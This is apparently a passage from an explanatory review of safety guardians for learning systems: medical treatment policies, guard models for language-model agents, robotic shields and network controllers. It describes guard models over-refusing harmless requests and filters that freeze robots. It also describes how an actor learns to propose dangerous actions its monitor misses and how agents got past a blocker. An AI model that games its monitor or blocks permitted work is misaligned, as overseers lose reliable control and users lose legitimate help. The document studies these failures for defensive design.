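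A simulator fitted to the records also reproduces their confounding. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the low dose only looked safer. A simulator fitted to those records would predict that giving everyone the low dose lowers mortality from 26% to 18%, when it would actually raise mortality to 30%. A familiarity guardian would not block this policy, because half the patients had received each dose. Scoring the policy on records from other patients at the same hospital would give the same wrong answer.

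Even without confounding, choosing the policy with the best estimated result makes that estimate too optimistic. Suppose 25 treatment plans all have a true mortality of 6%, and the estimate for each is typically off by two percentage points in either direction. The plan that looks best will have an estimated mortality of about 2% on average, although its true mortality is still 6%. Familiarity guardians reduce this bias because estimates for common treatments have smaller errors. How much of OGSRL's drop from 6.32% to 1.38% comes from such errors is unknown.

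Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, recommends reporting at least two kinds of off-policy estimate where possible, along with the share of decisions for which the data provide little support. Agreement between the estimates is reassuring but not conclusive, because they can share the same false assumptions. Yan et al. and Tumay et al. each relied on a simulator alone.

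### Is familiar treatment safe treatment?

Staying close to past practice may be safer because doctors have training and see things at the bedside that never reach the records. A dose that none of them has given to a certain kind of patient is therefore often a bad idea. For example, the pump data contain few cases of unstable patients on a low pump level, presumably because doctors avoid that combination or quickly turn the pump up again. Gottesman and colleagues also conclude that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice, since estimates are better when the new policy stays close to the old one. Yan and colleagues obtained erratic policies without a guardian, which shows what can happen when a policy strays from past practice.

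But common practice can be harmful. Best Practice AI's *Researchers develop a model to provide individualised and clinically interpretable treatment decisions* quotes the AI Clinician's developers as saying that current use of fluids and vasopressors is suboptimal and likely harms some sepsis patients. In the hazard study by Festor and colleagues, doctors left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time. A familiarity guardian would easily allow such a common decision, whether or not the doctors had good reasons for it. Gottesman and colleagues warn that improper use of these systems can replicate bad practices instead of improving them.

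A rare treatment can also be the right one. It may be rare because it is dangerous, because it is new, or because few patients need it, and the records look the same in each case. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their conservative approach may keep the system from discovering better treatments. If medical guidelines change, the guardian will favour the old practice until enough new records accumulate.

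The guardian offers no guidance on treating a patient whose combination of values hardly appears in the records, because every treatment for that patient is unfamiliar. Zhao argues that a system should act differently when it is uncertain, for instance by withholding advice, asking for more information or calling a human. OGSRL and CORMPO use familiarity only during training, and the finished policy recommends a dose or pump level for every patient, however unusual. Running the same familiarity check at the bedside and referring unfamiliar patients to a doctor would be simple, and probably more useful than another improvement in simulated reward.

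How often doctors have used a treatment is a sensible test of whether the data can support any prediction about it, but only weak evidence of whether it helps. Zhao makes a similar point about cautious algorithms in general, writing that their caution is "not a certificate of clinical safety".

### From records to patients

Zhao describes six stages of evidence for reinforcement learning in health care: defining the problem, checking whether the records can answer it, estimating the policy's value, stress-testing the estimate, testing the policy in real care, and monitoring it afterwards. OGSRL and CORMPO have reached the third stage, but their evidence from the second is weak. Yan and colleagues tested their policy on data from only one hospital system. Tumay and colleagues still plan to have intensive care doctors review their measures of stability and weaning, and to study whether the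 policies transfer to other patients and hospitals.

No prospective trial of either system appears to have been published by late 2026. The AI Clinician, which has no guardian, has come closest to bedside use. According to Veeva's listing of the study, *AI Clinician XP2*, the researchers first ran the program in "shadow mode", showing off-duty doctors its advice on batches of patient data. They then planned to run it in real time beside patients in four intensive care units in two British hospital groups. A copy of the registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), gives a planned enrolment of 64 and end date of June 2023. The study was observational and too small, with 64 participants, to show an effect on survival. Its status is "unknown", the entry dates from February 2023, and no results appear to have been published.

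Newer sepsis research still relies mostly on old records. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used conservative Q-learning to recommend steroid doses in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*. They tested the policy on a second database, which Yan and colleagues did not do, but their study was also retrospective. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review of sepsis therapy, notes a lack of prospective studies that demonstrate outcomes. Randomised experiments are more common in mobile health, where programs choose when to send reminders or exercise suggestions. An unhelpful message does little harm, so researchers can assign messages at random and measure what happens. Zhao cautions that these studies often measure short-term changes in behaviour rather than lasting health.

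If OGSRL really reduced mortality from 6.32% to 1.38%, a randomised trial with about 630 patients would have a 90% chance of detecting the reduction at the usual 5% significance level. If it really reduced mortality by only a tenth, from 6.3% to 5.7%, a trial would need about 59,000 patients to have the same chance of detecting it.

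## How do guardians work on language models and other software agents?

Guardians for language models usually learn from judgements about whether a piece of text is acceptable, not from recorded outcomes such as the deaths that guardians for sepsis treatment can learn from. The most common type is the guard model, a second and often smaller language model. It reads a user's request, the main model's reply or a proposed tool call, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and returns a verdict.

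### The same parts, made of text

The actor is the main language model, and its actions are replies and tool calls. The state is the conversation, including any web pages or files that tools have returned. A robot's failure signal is an event such as a fall, while for text it is a label from people or other language models that marks an example as harmful or harmless. A guard model therefore learns to predict the labellers' judgement, including their mistakes. Its verdict acts as the gate that allows or blocks an action, and the usual fallback is a refusal.

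Early guard models, such as Meta's LlamaGuard, check text against a fixed list of harms, including violence and self-harm. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that no such list covers, in which Air Canada's chatbot mistakenly offered customers refunds and a tribunal held the airline responsible. A fixed list can also be too strict. For example, a filter for sexual content might block a medical chatbot from discussing anatomy, which it has to do.

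### Rules written by the user

DynaGuard therefore receives the rules together with the conversation. To create training data, the researchers wrote about 500 rules by hand, such as "Do not give discounts", and used language models to expand them to 5,000. They combined these into 40,000 different policies, and language models wrote conversations in which a chatbot followed or broke them. GPT-4o then labelled each conversation one rule at a time, since general-purpose models are best at judging single rules. DynaGuard has the harder task of judging the whole policy at once. Three people checked 743 of the more difficult examples and agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

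The model first learned through supervised fine-tuning to reproduce the labels of 80,000 examples, half of them from older safety datasets. It then went through reinforcement learning on 11,000 examples. It answered each one several times, and training reinforced the answers that scored above average.

The test set has 543 conversations with new rules. Hoover and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of violations a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The largest DynaGuard scored 73.1, GPT-4o-mini 70.1 and LlamaGuard 3 13.1. DynaGuard can also explain which rule a reply broke, so the main model can try again instead of refusing. This feedback raised a small model's accuracy on an instruction-following test from 57.3% to 63.8%, while three other guard models did not improve it.

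*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach from conversations to agents that use tools. Whether an agent may email a document depends on the rules of the organisation it works for. The details of a rule also matter. If a deletion fails, the agent has broken a rule against attempting deletions but not one against completing them. The researchers therefore trained the guardian on pairs of examples that differ only in a rule or only in the agent's actions, such as refusing a request instead of carrying it out.

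AdaGuard has to list every rule the agent broke. During reinforcement learning, a fully correct list earns a reward of 1 and an unreadable answer earns −1. An incorrect list earns

−0.5 + F_set + 0.25 · F_seq,

minus a small penalty if the answer is long. F_set measures how well the reported rules match the correct ones, and F_seq also takes their order into account. Suppose an agent broke rules 2 and 5, and the guard reports only rule 2. Both scores are then 2/3, so the reward is about 0.33. If it reports no violation, the reward is −0.5.

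Feng and colleagues tested AdaGuard on 1,000 examples of their own and on DynaGuard's test set. About half of the examples in each set contain a violation.

| Guard | AdaGuard's test: missed | AdaGuard's test: false alarms | DynaGuard's test: missed | DynaGuard's test: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, largest version | 17.8% | 3.2% | 25.1% | 21.4% |
| DynaGuard, largest version | 27.0% | 44.8% | 31.1% | 9.1% |
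| GPT-5.2 | 6.2% | 41.6% | 25.1% | 9.1% |

Both specialised guards raised far fewer false alarms on the test their developers built. Their results on new rules from another source are probably a better guide to how they would perform at a new company. Where violations are rare, most of AdaGuard's alarms would be false even with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%.

Reinforcement learning raised the largest model's accuracy only slightly, from 88.4% to 89.5% on AdaGuard's test and from 74.8% to 76.8% on DynaGuard's. AdaGuard judges records of what an agent has done, often including the result, so its verdict may come too late to stop an action such as sending an email. Feng and colleagues say more study is needed on how reliably such guards can support intervention, and they recommend human review of important decisions.

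### Over-caution, and advice instead of blocking

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, found that supervised fine-tuning can make a guard model over-cautious. They trained their guard, GuardAdvisor, on a collection of more than 200,000 harmful and harmless requests. As they added supervised examples, it recognised more of the harmful requests but also flagged more of the harmless ones, and its average accuracy hardly changed. The researchers then added reinforcement learning, using some sources of harmless requests that the guard had not seen before:

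| Training | Harmless requests judged correctly | Harmful requests judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.0% | 97.8% |
| Plus reinforcement learning with one new source | 75.2% | 96.0% |
| With seven new sources | 87.5% | 84.3% |
| With balanced categories as well | 95.1% | 86.0% |

After supervised training alone, the guard misclassified almost a third of harmless requests. When reinforcement learning used only familiar kinds of harmless requests, the guard received almost perfect rewards in training but did worse on harmless requests in the test. It had apparently learned to recognize the harmless requests in its training data and treated others as suspicious. Fixing this raised errors on harmful requests from 2% to 14%.

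Huang and colleagues also designed their guard, GuardAdvisor, to advise the main model instead of blocking flagged requests. GuardAdvisor writes a short explanation of its concern, and the system adds this to the start of the user's request for the main model to read. If the guard flags a request for a love story, the model can still write one that isn't explicit. The guard also adds advice to some harmless requests, for instance when typos might confuse the model or when a user asks for live data that the model can't access.

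A language model compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with and without this advice, and preferred the answer with advice for 63% of requests with typos and similar noise and 69% of requests that tested honesty about the model's limits. All of these requests were harmless, so the comparison doesn't measure how often a model follows a warning about a harmful one. False alarms do much less harm when the guardian only gives advice, but the model can also ignore correct warnings. The extra delay was 2% to 10%, depending on how many requests were harmful.

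### A guardrail that looks ahead

All these guards judge text, but Pandya, Bland and colleagues argue in *From Refusal to Recovery*, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, that an agent's safety depends on where its actions lead. They also point out that refusing can be dangerous. If a language model is driving a car towards an obstacle and refuses to steer, the car will crash.

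One of their tests shows why looking ahead matters. A shopping agent had seven items in its cart, worth $469.89, and a budget of $50. It could remove at most five items before checkout. An unguarded Llama model first removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. After the third removal, it could no longer meet the budget, because even if it then removed the two most expensive items left, the remaining two would cost $50.99. A guard that judged each step separately would have no reason to block that third removal, since it brought the total closer to the budget.

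The researchers' guardrail, ReGuard, uses a *failure margin* ℓ, which measures how far the current state is from failure. For the shopper, it is the budget minus the cart total. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. A negative margin means failure. The safety value of a situation z is

V(z) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ).

The value V is the smallest margin that will occur from now on if the agent does everything it can to stay safe. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. In the shopping example, if only the margin at checkout counts, V was $18.54 before the third removal and −$0.99 after it. Situations where V is zero or more form the safe set, the counterpart of the recovery region in the Simplex architecture.

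A robot's position and speed can describe its state, but a language-model agent has only text, such as "The first obstacle is 26.06 m away". ReGuard is itself a small language model with one billion parameters, and z is its internal numerical representation of the recent text and actions. It learns to estimate the safety value of each action a from

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s′) + γ · min{ℓ(s′), max Q(z′, a′)},

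where s′ is the next state of the world, z′ its representation and a′ the next action. The minimum keeps track of the worst margin along the way. The maximum assumes that the best available action follows, as in the method for detecting medical dead-ends. The margins come from a simulator, so ReGuard learns from what actually happened and needs no judge.

The discount factor γ makes training stable but can make a dangerous action look safe. Suppose the car will be 5 metres from an obstacle after the next step, but even the best steering afterwards leads to a value of −0.5. With γ = 0.9, the estimate is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0.05. This is positive, so the action counts as safe even though a crash is certain. A γ closer to 1 avoids this error.

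The guardian uses the same safety estimates, called Q, to check actions and choose replacements. An action passes if its Q is above zero. Otherwise, the system executes the action with the highest Q. When ReGuard writes whole sentences, it adds its safety estimates to an ordinary language model's scores for each next word to keep the text fluent.

### What the driving tests found

In the main test, a simulated car had to reach the right-hand side of a map, and at each step the model chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. Pandya and colleagues first let each safety policy drive the whole way.

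| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same method as ReGuard, with exact positions instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained to copy that driver's actions | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The fourth row is the most informative for guard models in general. Training on a language model's judgment of each action worked much worse than training on real consequences, because the language model couldn't predict which actions would lead to a crash. Newer general-purpose models would probably drive better than GPT-5 did with minimal reasoning, and judge actions better too.

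ReGuard's monitor recognised 99% of safe actions, but only 56% of the actions after which its own fallback failed to save the car. Pandya and colleagues explain that the monitor overestimates how well the fallback can recover. Letting 44% of such actions through is a serious weakness in a safety device, even though the final success rate was good.

The researchers then used ReGuard with three Llama models of different sizes, without retraining it. It led to the highest success rate with all three. They compared it with a classifier built like LlamaGuard, which they had trained to predict whether the next step would end in failure. When the classifier predicted failure, the simulation stopped. Stopping the simulation led to the fewest failures, but the cars reached their goal no more often than without a guard, and a real car can't stop instantly.

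Replacing the stop with a recovery policy didn't help much either. One such policy was the driver in the second row of the table, which reached the goal 81.9% of the time when it drove from the start. But the classifier detected danger only one step ahead, when it was often too late to steer away. ReGuard learns its monitor and fallback together, so it intervenes while the fallback still has a chance to avoid the danger.

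In another test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver, played by a language model. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering direction, so the test measured how well it could persuade the driver. With its advice, the driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. A second driver followed advice only if it sounded urgent. This driver's success rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, partly because ReGuard adapted its wording, for example by writing "RIGHT" in capitals. ReGuard intervened at 62% of steps with the first driver and 72% with the second, so its advice was closer to continuous guidance than to occasional correction.

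The shopping test was much smaller. ReGuard stayed within budget for seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The unguarded Llama models did so for four or five.

ReGuard needs a simulator that reliably shows when an agent has failed. Such simulators exist for driving games and shopping carts, but not for most office work. ReGuard also learns only one definition of failure, so it must be retrained for each new rule. DynaGuard and AdaGuard accept new rules immediately, but they don't calculate, as ReGuard does, whether the agent can still avoid breaking them. Pandya and colleagues leave it to future work to build a guardrail that can do both.

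### When nobody can define the safe set

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) applies five ideas from robotics to conversations, where failure is much harder to define than a shopping cart going over budget. The ideas are a set of safe states, a shield that acts before the output, looking ahead, a separate fallback, and supervision at several levels. The paper's framework, the Grounded Observer, pairs a language model with an observer that scores each proposed reply against a list of rules. Each rule has a tolerance, so designers can enforce some strictly and others loosely.

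For example, a rule might require an empathy score of at least 0.50 when a user is frustrated. A reply that scores 0.47 is 0.03 too low, so it passes with a tolerance of 0.05, but with a tolerance of 0.01 the model has to write a new reply. A reply that scores 0.21 fails in both cases. If the model keeps failing, the system can use a prepared reply.

The researchers used the framework in three projects. In the first, it kept a chatbot's small talk from turning into lectures and offers of help, which the chatbot produced even when instructed to converse casually. In the second, a robot helped autistic adults practise small talk at home. The most important safety measure there was often to skip the session, which the system did if it detected several people in conversation. In the third, a robot spent a month in a school's calming room, where it talked, drew and did breathing exercises with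 upset children. One observer checked the robot's behaviour within each activity, and another decided when to switch activities or stay silent.

The comparison with robots is also weaker for these projects because failure is harder to define and measure. A robot 40 centimetres from a staircase is a measurable distance from failure, whereas an empathy score of 0.47 is a program's estimate of something people disagree about, and the limit of 0.50 is a design choice. Small talk can also go wrong gradually, without any single reply being unacceptable. Ramnauth and colleagues write that it has "no crisp failure condition".

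The safe set can also change quickly. An open question may be fine for a calm child but make things worse for an overwhelmed one. Interrupting a child would normally count as a mistake, but sometimes the robot had to do it. The observer can respond to such changes only if it detects them, and it can miss them because of background noise or a misread emotion.

The formal definition is also hard to apply. Ramnauth and colleagues call an action admissible if it leads to a safe state whatever the user or environment does next. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every reply, since nearly anything can upset a person. A probabilistic shield, like the one for drones, would be less strict, but nobody has a good enough model of how an upset child behaves to build one.

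The researchers acknowledge that their framework offers no absolute guarantees and that the three projects don't show it to be better than other methods. The framework's practical advantage is that designers can inspect and change the rules without retraining the language model, because the rules are separate from it.

### Turning discovered failures into rules

Computer networks are a much easier setting because researchers can measure performance and replay the same conditions as often as they like. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) presents REGUARD, a system that protects network controllers trained by reinforcement learning. It is unrelated to the guardrail of almost the same name. The researchers tested REGUARD on Pensieve, which sets the quality of streamed video; Sage, which decides how fast to send data; and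 Park, which distributes jobs among servers.

Failure here means avoidable poor performance. If a connection breaks down completely, no controller can do well, so REGUARD looks for conditions e with a large *regret*:

R(e) = J(best reference, e) − J(controller, e),

where J is the expected total reward. The references are mostly established algorithms, and the system uses whichever does best under those conditions. A second reinforcement learner designs the network conditions and earns more reward the larger the regret. In one case, on a fast connection that occasionally lost data, Sage slowed down so much that it sent 94% less than a standard algorithm.

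REGUARD then compares the controller's action with the better algorithm's in each situation. It labels the controller's action as too aggressive, too timid or fine, and searches for simple conditions that predict these labels. For example, Park kept sending small jobs to slow servers while fast ones were idle. One resulting rule detects when a small job arrives, a slow server has a backlog and a fast server has room. Other rules then make fast servers available, and Park chooses among the permitted ones. For Sage, the rules raise or lower the sending rate by a fixed amount. When no rule applies, the controller's action goes through unchanged.

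The first set of rules closed 79% to 85% of the performance gaps found by the search. The researchers then searched for new failures in the protected controllers and relearned the rules from all the data. After three rounds, the average gap fell from 63.8% to 3.8% for Sage. For Park it ended at 2.4%, but the paper gives the starting gap as both 43.5% and 33.5%. Only 33.5% fits the reported reduction of 92.7%.

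The rules also slightly improved performance under normal conditions, whereas retraining the controllers on difficult cases could make it much worse, increasing Sage's gap up to 15-fold. The rules took little time to run. Sage has to decide every 10 milliseconds, and the rules raised its computing time from 41% of that limit to about 50%.

Hè and colleagues prove that the regret they find is a lower bound on the controller's worst-case regret. Their search can therefore show that a controller has a serious weakness, but it can't rule out others. The 3.8% gap that remained for Sage is an average over the failures the last search found, and a better search or reference algorithm might reveal larger gaps.

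## When does a guardian fail, or make a system look safer than it is?

Guardians fail in six main ways. Three lead to accidents: the guardian detects the risk too late, it is confident about a situation it has no data on, or the actor learns to propose risky actions that the guardian misses. The other three can leave the accident count low, so they are easier to overlook. The guardian may keep blocking safe actions because it never learns that they are safe, it may stop the robot from doing anything, or it may hide how dangerous the actor is on its own.

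### Alarms that come too late

An alarm helps only if the fallback can still prevent the accident. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes a simulated test with a pole balanced on a moving cart. A safety policy first learned to return the cart and pole to a calm state, and then an actor learned to drive the cart to given positions. A gate estimated how many steps the safety policy would need to restore calm, averaged over the worst 10% of cases. The safety policy took over when this estimate rose above 70 steps and returned control to the actor when it fell below 30.

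With these settings, the actor made at most 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps and reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an actor without a guardian. When the safety policy took over at 30 steps instead of 70, the actor made no mistakes but reached very few goals.

All the mistakes happened while the safety policy was in control. The researchers conclude that the gate detected the danger but switched too late. But the safety policy's critics gave very different estimates before a typical mistake, which suggests that the policy had little training in those states. A better safety policy might have saved the cart from the same position. Results also varied widely between safety policies that differed only in their random seed. With one, the actor made no mistakes in three training runs, and with another, it made more than 25. A switch that is early enough for a good safety policy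 can therefore be too late for a poor one, such as SafeExplorer's recovery policy for Walker2D.

The way researchers label their data can also make alarms late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) labels an action as unsafe only if it leads directly to a violation. If a robot has been sliding towards the stairs for ten time steps, only its last action gets this label. The paper's guardian, ADVICE, roughly halved violations compared with earlier methods. But when it finds no alternative that it predicts to be safe, which is likely after a late alarm, it executes the action it has just judged unsafe because that action promises the most reward. Taking the least risky action available, as the conservative safety critic does, seems better.

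The best remedy is to check the fallback before every action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a learned model to predict what would happen if the actor's action went ahead and a simple backup controller then took over for N steps. The action passes only if, with high probability, the system stays within its limits throughout and reaches a region where the backup controller can keep it indefinitely. The Simplex architecture makes the same check using engineers' equations instead of a learned model.

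The small risks accepted at each step add up, so keeping the total risk below 1% over 1,000 steps means accepting no more than 0.001% per step. The guarantee also requires smooth dynamics, known limits on disturbances, and a backup controller with a known safe region. Robots with simple mechanics can often meet these conditions, but a hospital treating a patient probably could not.

### Confidence about unfamiliar situations

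Many newer guardians for robots with cameras rely on a world model, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how these numbers will change. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) explains that such models often turn unfamiliar images into latent states that look familiar. For example, a model might encode a glass staircase as an ordinary floor. A guardian that receives only the latent state then cannot detect that the image was unfamiliar. According to *When World Models Lie* (2026), a world model can also wrongly predict harmless outcomes for unsafe actions, which delays the guardian's intervention.

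Both papers propose remedies. The first treats high uncertainty in the world model as a hazard, so the guardian learns to keep the robot away from unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers. The second compares each prediction with what the robot observes next. As the errors grow, the guardian checks a wider range of possible states and acts on the worst of them. This works for gradual changes, but the guardian becomes more cautious only after some predictions have been wrong. If the floor by the stairs is suddenly wet, the robot may fall the first time a prediction is wrong.

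Neither remedy helps if the latent state leaves out the information that distinguishes safe states from unsafe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share one latent state, so the guardian has to treat them alike. For example, if the network discards the height of a step, the guardian must either stop the robot at every door sill or let it drive off the stairs. The paper compares three ways of using safety labels: training a classifier on top of a finished world model, including the labels in the world model's training, and training a separate network on the labels alone. The separate network confused safe and unsafe states least often, and its guardian refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

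A wrong model of the robot's physics can make a guardian too cautious or too lenient. The rover in the Neural Simplex tests needed 20 centimetres to stop from top speed. On a floor slippery enough to halve its braking power, it needs 40 centimetres, so the guardian intervenes too late. With brakes twice as strong, it needs only 10 centimetres, so the guardian stops it earlier than necessary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) reports both kinds of error for a critic that relied on a fixed model of the robot's dynamics. A critic that received the proposed action directly, bypassing that model, performed better when conditions changed.

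The actor can also lead the system into states that the safety policy rarely visited in training. This happened in the cart test because the actor and the safety policy pursued different goals. The researchers suggest training the safety policy further while the actor learns, and having the gate respond when the critics disagree. The USB tests of SEVI, whose gate also limits uncertainty, support having the gate respond to disagreement.

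### Blocked actions leave no results

If a guardian lets a dangerous action through, the robot falls and the guardian can learn from its mistake. If it blocks a safe action, nothing happens, and nothing in the record distinguishes this false alarm from a correct one. Suppose the staircase robot makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 would end in a fall:

| Proposal | Guardian's decision | Number | Observed result |
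|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Allowed | 900 | 900 without a fall |
| Dangerous | Allowed | 5 | 5 falls |
| Safe | Blocked | 80 | None |
| Dangerous | Blocked | 15 | None |

The designers know that 5 of the 905 executed actions ended in a fall, but they can't tell that 80 of the 95 blocked actions were safe. If the guardian keeps learning from these records, the five falls will make it more cautious in similar situations. The 80 safe actions were never executed, so they produce no results that could make it less cautious. The conservative safety critic could make this worse, because it rates actions missing from the data as riskier, and blocking an action keeps it out of the data.

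Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail decisions, where courts can observe whether defendants reoffend before trial only if a judge has released them. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes the same problem after cardiac arrest. Doctors' treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed chance to recover, so testing a prediction model only on those patients can give a misleading estimate of its accuracy. A treatment guardian would have this problem as well as confounding by indication.

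*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) writes the effect on the training data as

p_train(i) ∝ p_cand(i) · e(i),

where p_cand(i) is how often the actor proposes action i, e(i) is the probability that the gate lets it through, and p_train(i) is the action's resulting share of the training data. If e(i) is zero, the data contain no results for that action, however often the actor proposes it. The paper's remedy is to give every action some minimum chance of going ahead. It isn't enough to choose at random among the permitted actions, because the blocked ones still have no chance.

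Suppose the gate lets through a random 2% of the actions it would otherwise block. Out of 10,000 proposals like those in the table, it would normally block 950, so 19 of these now go ahead. On average, 16 are safe and 3 end in a fall. Since each of the 19 represents 50 blocked actions, the designers can estimate that about 800 of the 950 alarms were false. Getting this estimate causes three falls, which may be acceptable for a robot in a simulator but not for one on a real staircase. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off between safety and exploration. Its shield keeps learning from new data, including some from actions it would not allow.

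There are easier ways to estimate what a blocked action would have done. A simulator can compute it, as in the "shadow mode" of Neural Simplex, or people can review a random sample of blocked actions. The cardiac arrest study asked experts to judge how patients would have fared under a different decision. These judgements can be wrong too, but their errors are at least partly independent of the guardian's.

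### The actor learns what the guardian misses

A guardian's detection rate depends on which dangerous actions the actor proposes. Suppose the staircase robot proposes 100 dangerous actions a day. Of these, 95 are to drive forwards towards the stairs, which the guardian always detects, and 5 are to reverse towards them, which it always misses because the camera faces forwards. The guardian's detection rate is then 95%.

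Reversing near the stairs saves time and usually ends well, so the actor earns reward for it, whereas driving forwards only gets it stopped. Further training therefore makes the actor reverse more often:

| | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous proposals, forwards | 95 | 0 |
| Dangerous proposals, in reverse | 5 | 20 |
| Blocked | 95 | 0 |
| Let through | 5 | 20 |
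| Detection rate | 95% | 0% |

Four times as many dangerous actions now reach the motors, although the guardian has not changed. The actor appears to have learned to be safe because it makes 80% fewer dangerous proposals and no longer triggers interventions, but the guardian misses every dangerous proposal that remains. Ordinary training can cause this even if the actor has no representation of the guardian. Training makes rewarded actions more frequent, and the guardian removes the reward only from the dangers it detects, so the actor can shift toward those it misses. If a missed action such as reversing always led to an immediate fall with a large penalty, the actor would learn to avoid it after some falls. The shift is most likely when the missed actions usually go well and only occasionally end in disaster.

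The clearest experimental example is still Road Runner, where agents eventually found a way past the Blocker. Newer experiments mostly show weaker, indirect effects. *FAITH* (2026) normally trains the actor on the filtered system, so the actor experiences the results of the filter's corrections. Without this, the actor earned less reward and safety fell slightly. The suspected cause is that the actor proposed more unsafe actions, which filled the training data and made it harder to learn a good filter. If so, an actor's behaviour can make its guardian worse even when the actor does not exploit a gap.

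Researchers disagree about whether the actor's own training needs to include safety. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an actor trained only on reward, with a safety filter checking every action, can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. This result relies on the filter to keep the system safe. *RECREG* (2026) covers shields that are still learning and may wrongly allow unsafe actions early on. An actor trained only on reward could learn to rely on those actions, so RECREG also includes safety in the actor's update rule. Including safety in the actor's training seems safer when the guardian is learned, because a learned guardian always misses some unsafe actions.

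Designers can also retrain the guardian on the current actor's proposals, and have people or a second sensor check a random sample of the actions it allowed. REGUARD's developers searched for new failures after each round of corrections, and the same search would be useful after each round of the actor's training. A fixed set of old test cases would not reveal the problem, because the guardian in the example above would still catch 95% of the original 100 proposals.

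### Standing still counts as safe

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* notes that agents trained with a strict limit on safety costs may meet it by not moving. A guardian can cause the same result by blocking almost every action. A robot that doesn't move rarely hits anything, so this guardian would look nearly perfect in a study that counts only violations.

In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) report a failure of their own evaluation. They wrote a filter for simulated robot arms to limit speed, stop movements out of the workspace and keep the arm out of a forbidden zone. Whenever the arm was in or near that zone, the filter replaced the entire action with zeros. They tested the filter with bursts of scripted unsafe commands, such as moving too fast or towards the edge of the workspace, running 50 episodes per task with the filter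 and 50 without.

| Task | Violations without filter | Violations with filter | Actions set to zero | Success without / with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 7,806 | 0 | 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Place an object | 9,165 | 70 | 97.9% | 0% / 0% |
| Stack two objects | 10,072 | 0 | 99.8% | 0% / 0% |
| Fit a nut on a peg | 8,469 | 152 | 98.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Sort several objects | 8,847 | 0 | 100% | 0% / 0% |
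| Insert a peg with two arms | 6,099 | 3,973 | 75.1% | 2% / 0% |

Violations fell by 98% to 100% on the five single-arm tasks because the robot barely moved. The forbidden zone was a 10-centimetre square in the middle of the workspace, and the filter added an 8-centimetre margin on every side, making a 26-centimetre square that the arm had to cross to do its work. Once the arm was inside, the filter also cancelled the commands that would have moved it out.

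The success rates are weak evidence that the filter stopped the robot. Four of the tasks used untrained policies that could not have succeeded anyway, and the trained policy for stacking also failed without the filter. On the two-arm task, the drop from 2% to 0% is a single episode out of 50. The share of actions set to zero is much better evidence.

In the two-arm task, the filter checked the position of only the first arm, so the scripted commands could drive the second arm out of bounds without the filter detecting it. About 65% of the violations remained, even though the filter cancelled three quarters of all actions for both arms.

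Another error in the original evaluation code made the filter look even better. The code never passed the arm's position to the filter, so the filter used a default position inside the forbidden zone and blocked every action. The evaluation recorded violations, blocked actions and computing time, but not whether the robot finished its task. Even so, the 100% blocking rate should have been a warning. Qin and colleagues suggest two simple checks that would have caught the errors: confirming that the filter permits a movement known to be good, and comparing the position it receives with the one the simulator reports.

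Learned guardians can fail in the same way. In their master's thesis, *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) tested several guardians on a simulated arm that moves an object past a wall. The table covers 150 attempts per method.

| Guardian | Task success | Attempts with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 94.0% |
| Recovery RL, threshold 0.5 | 0.0% | 6.0% |
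| Recovery RL, threshold 0.8 | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| Their own guardrail | 95.3% | 13.3% |

With a threshold of 0.5, Recovery RL had the fewest collisions but never completed the task, because its recovery actions prevented any progress towards the goal. Chen and Nan trained each method only once, and Recovery RL might do better with more tuning. Their own guardrail makes small corrections at moderate risk and hands over control only in an emergency.

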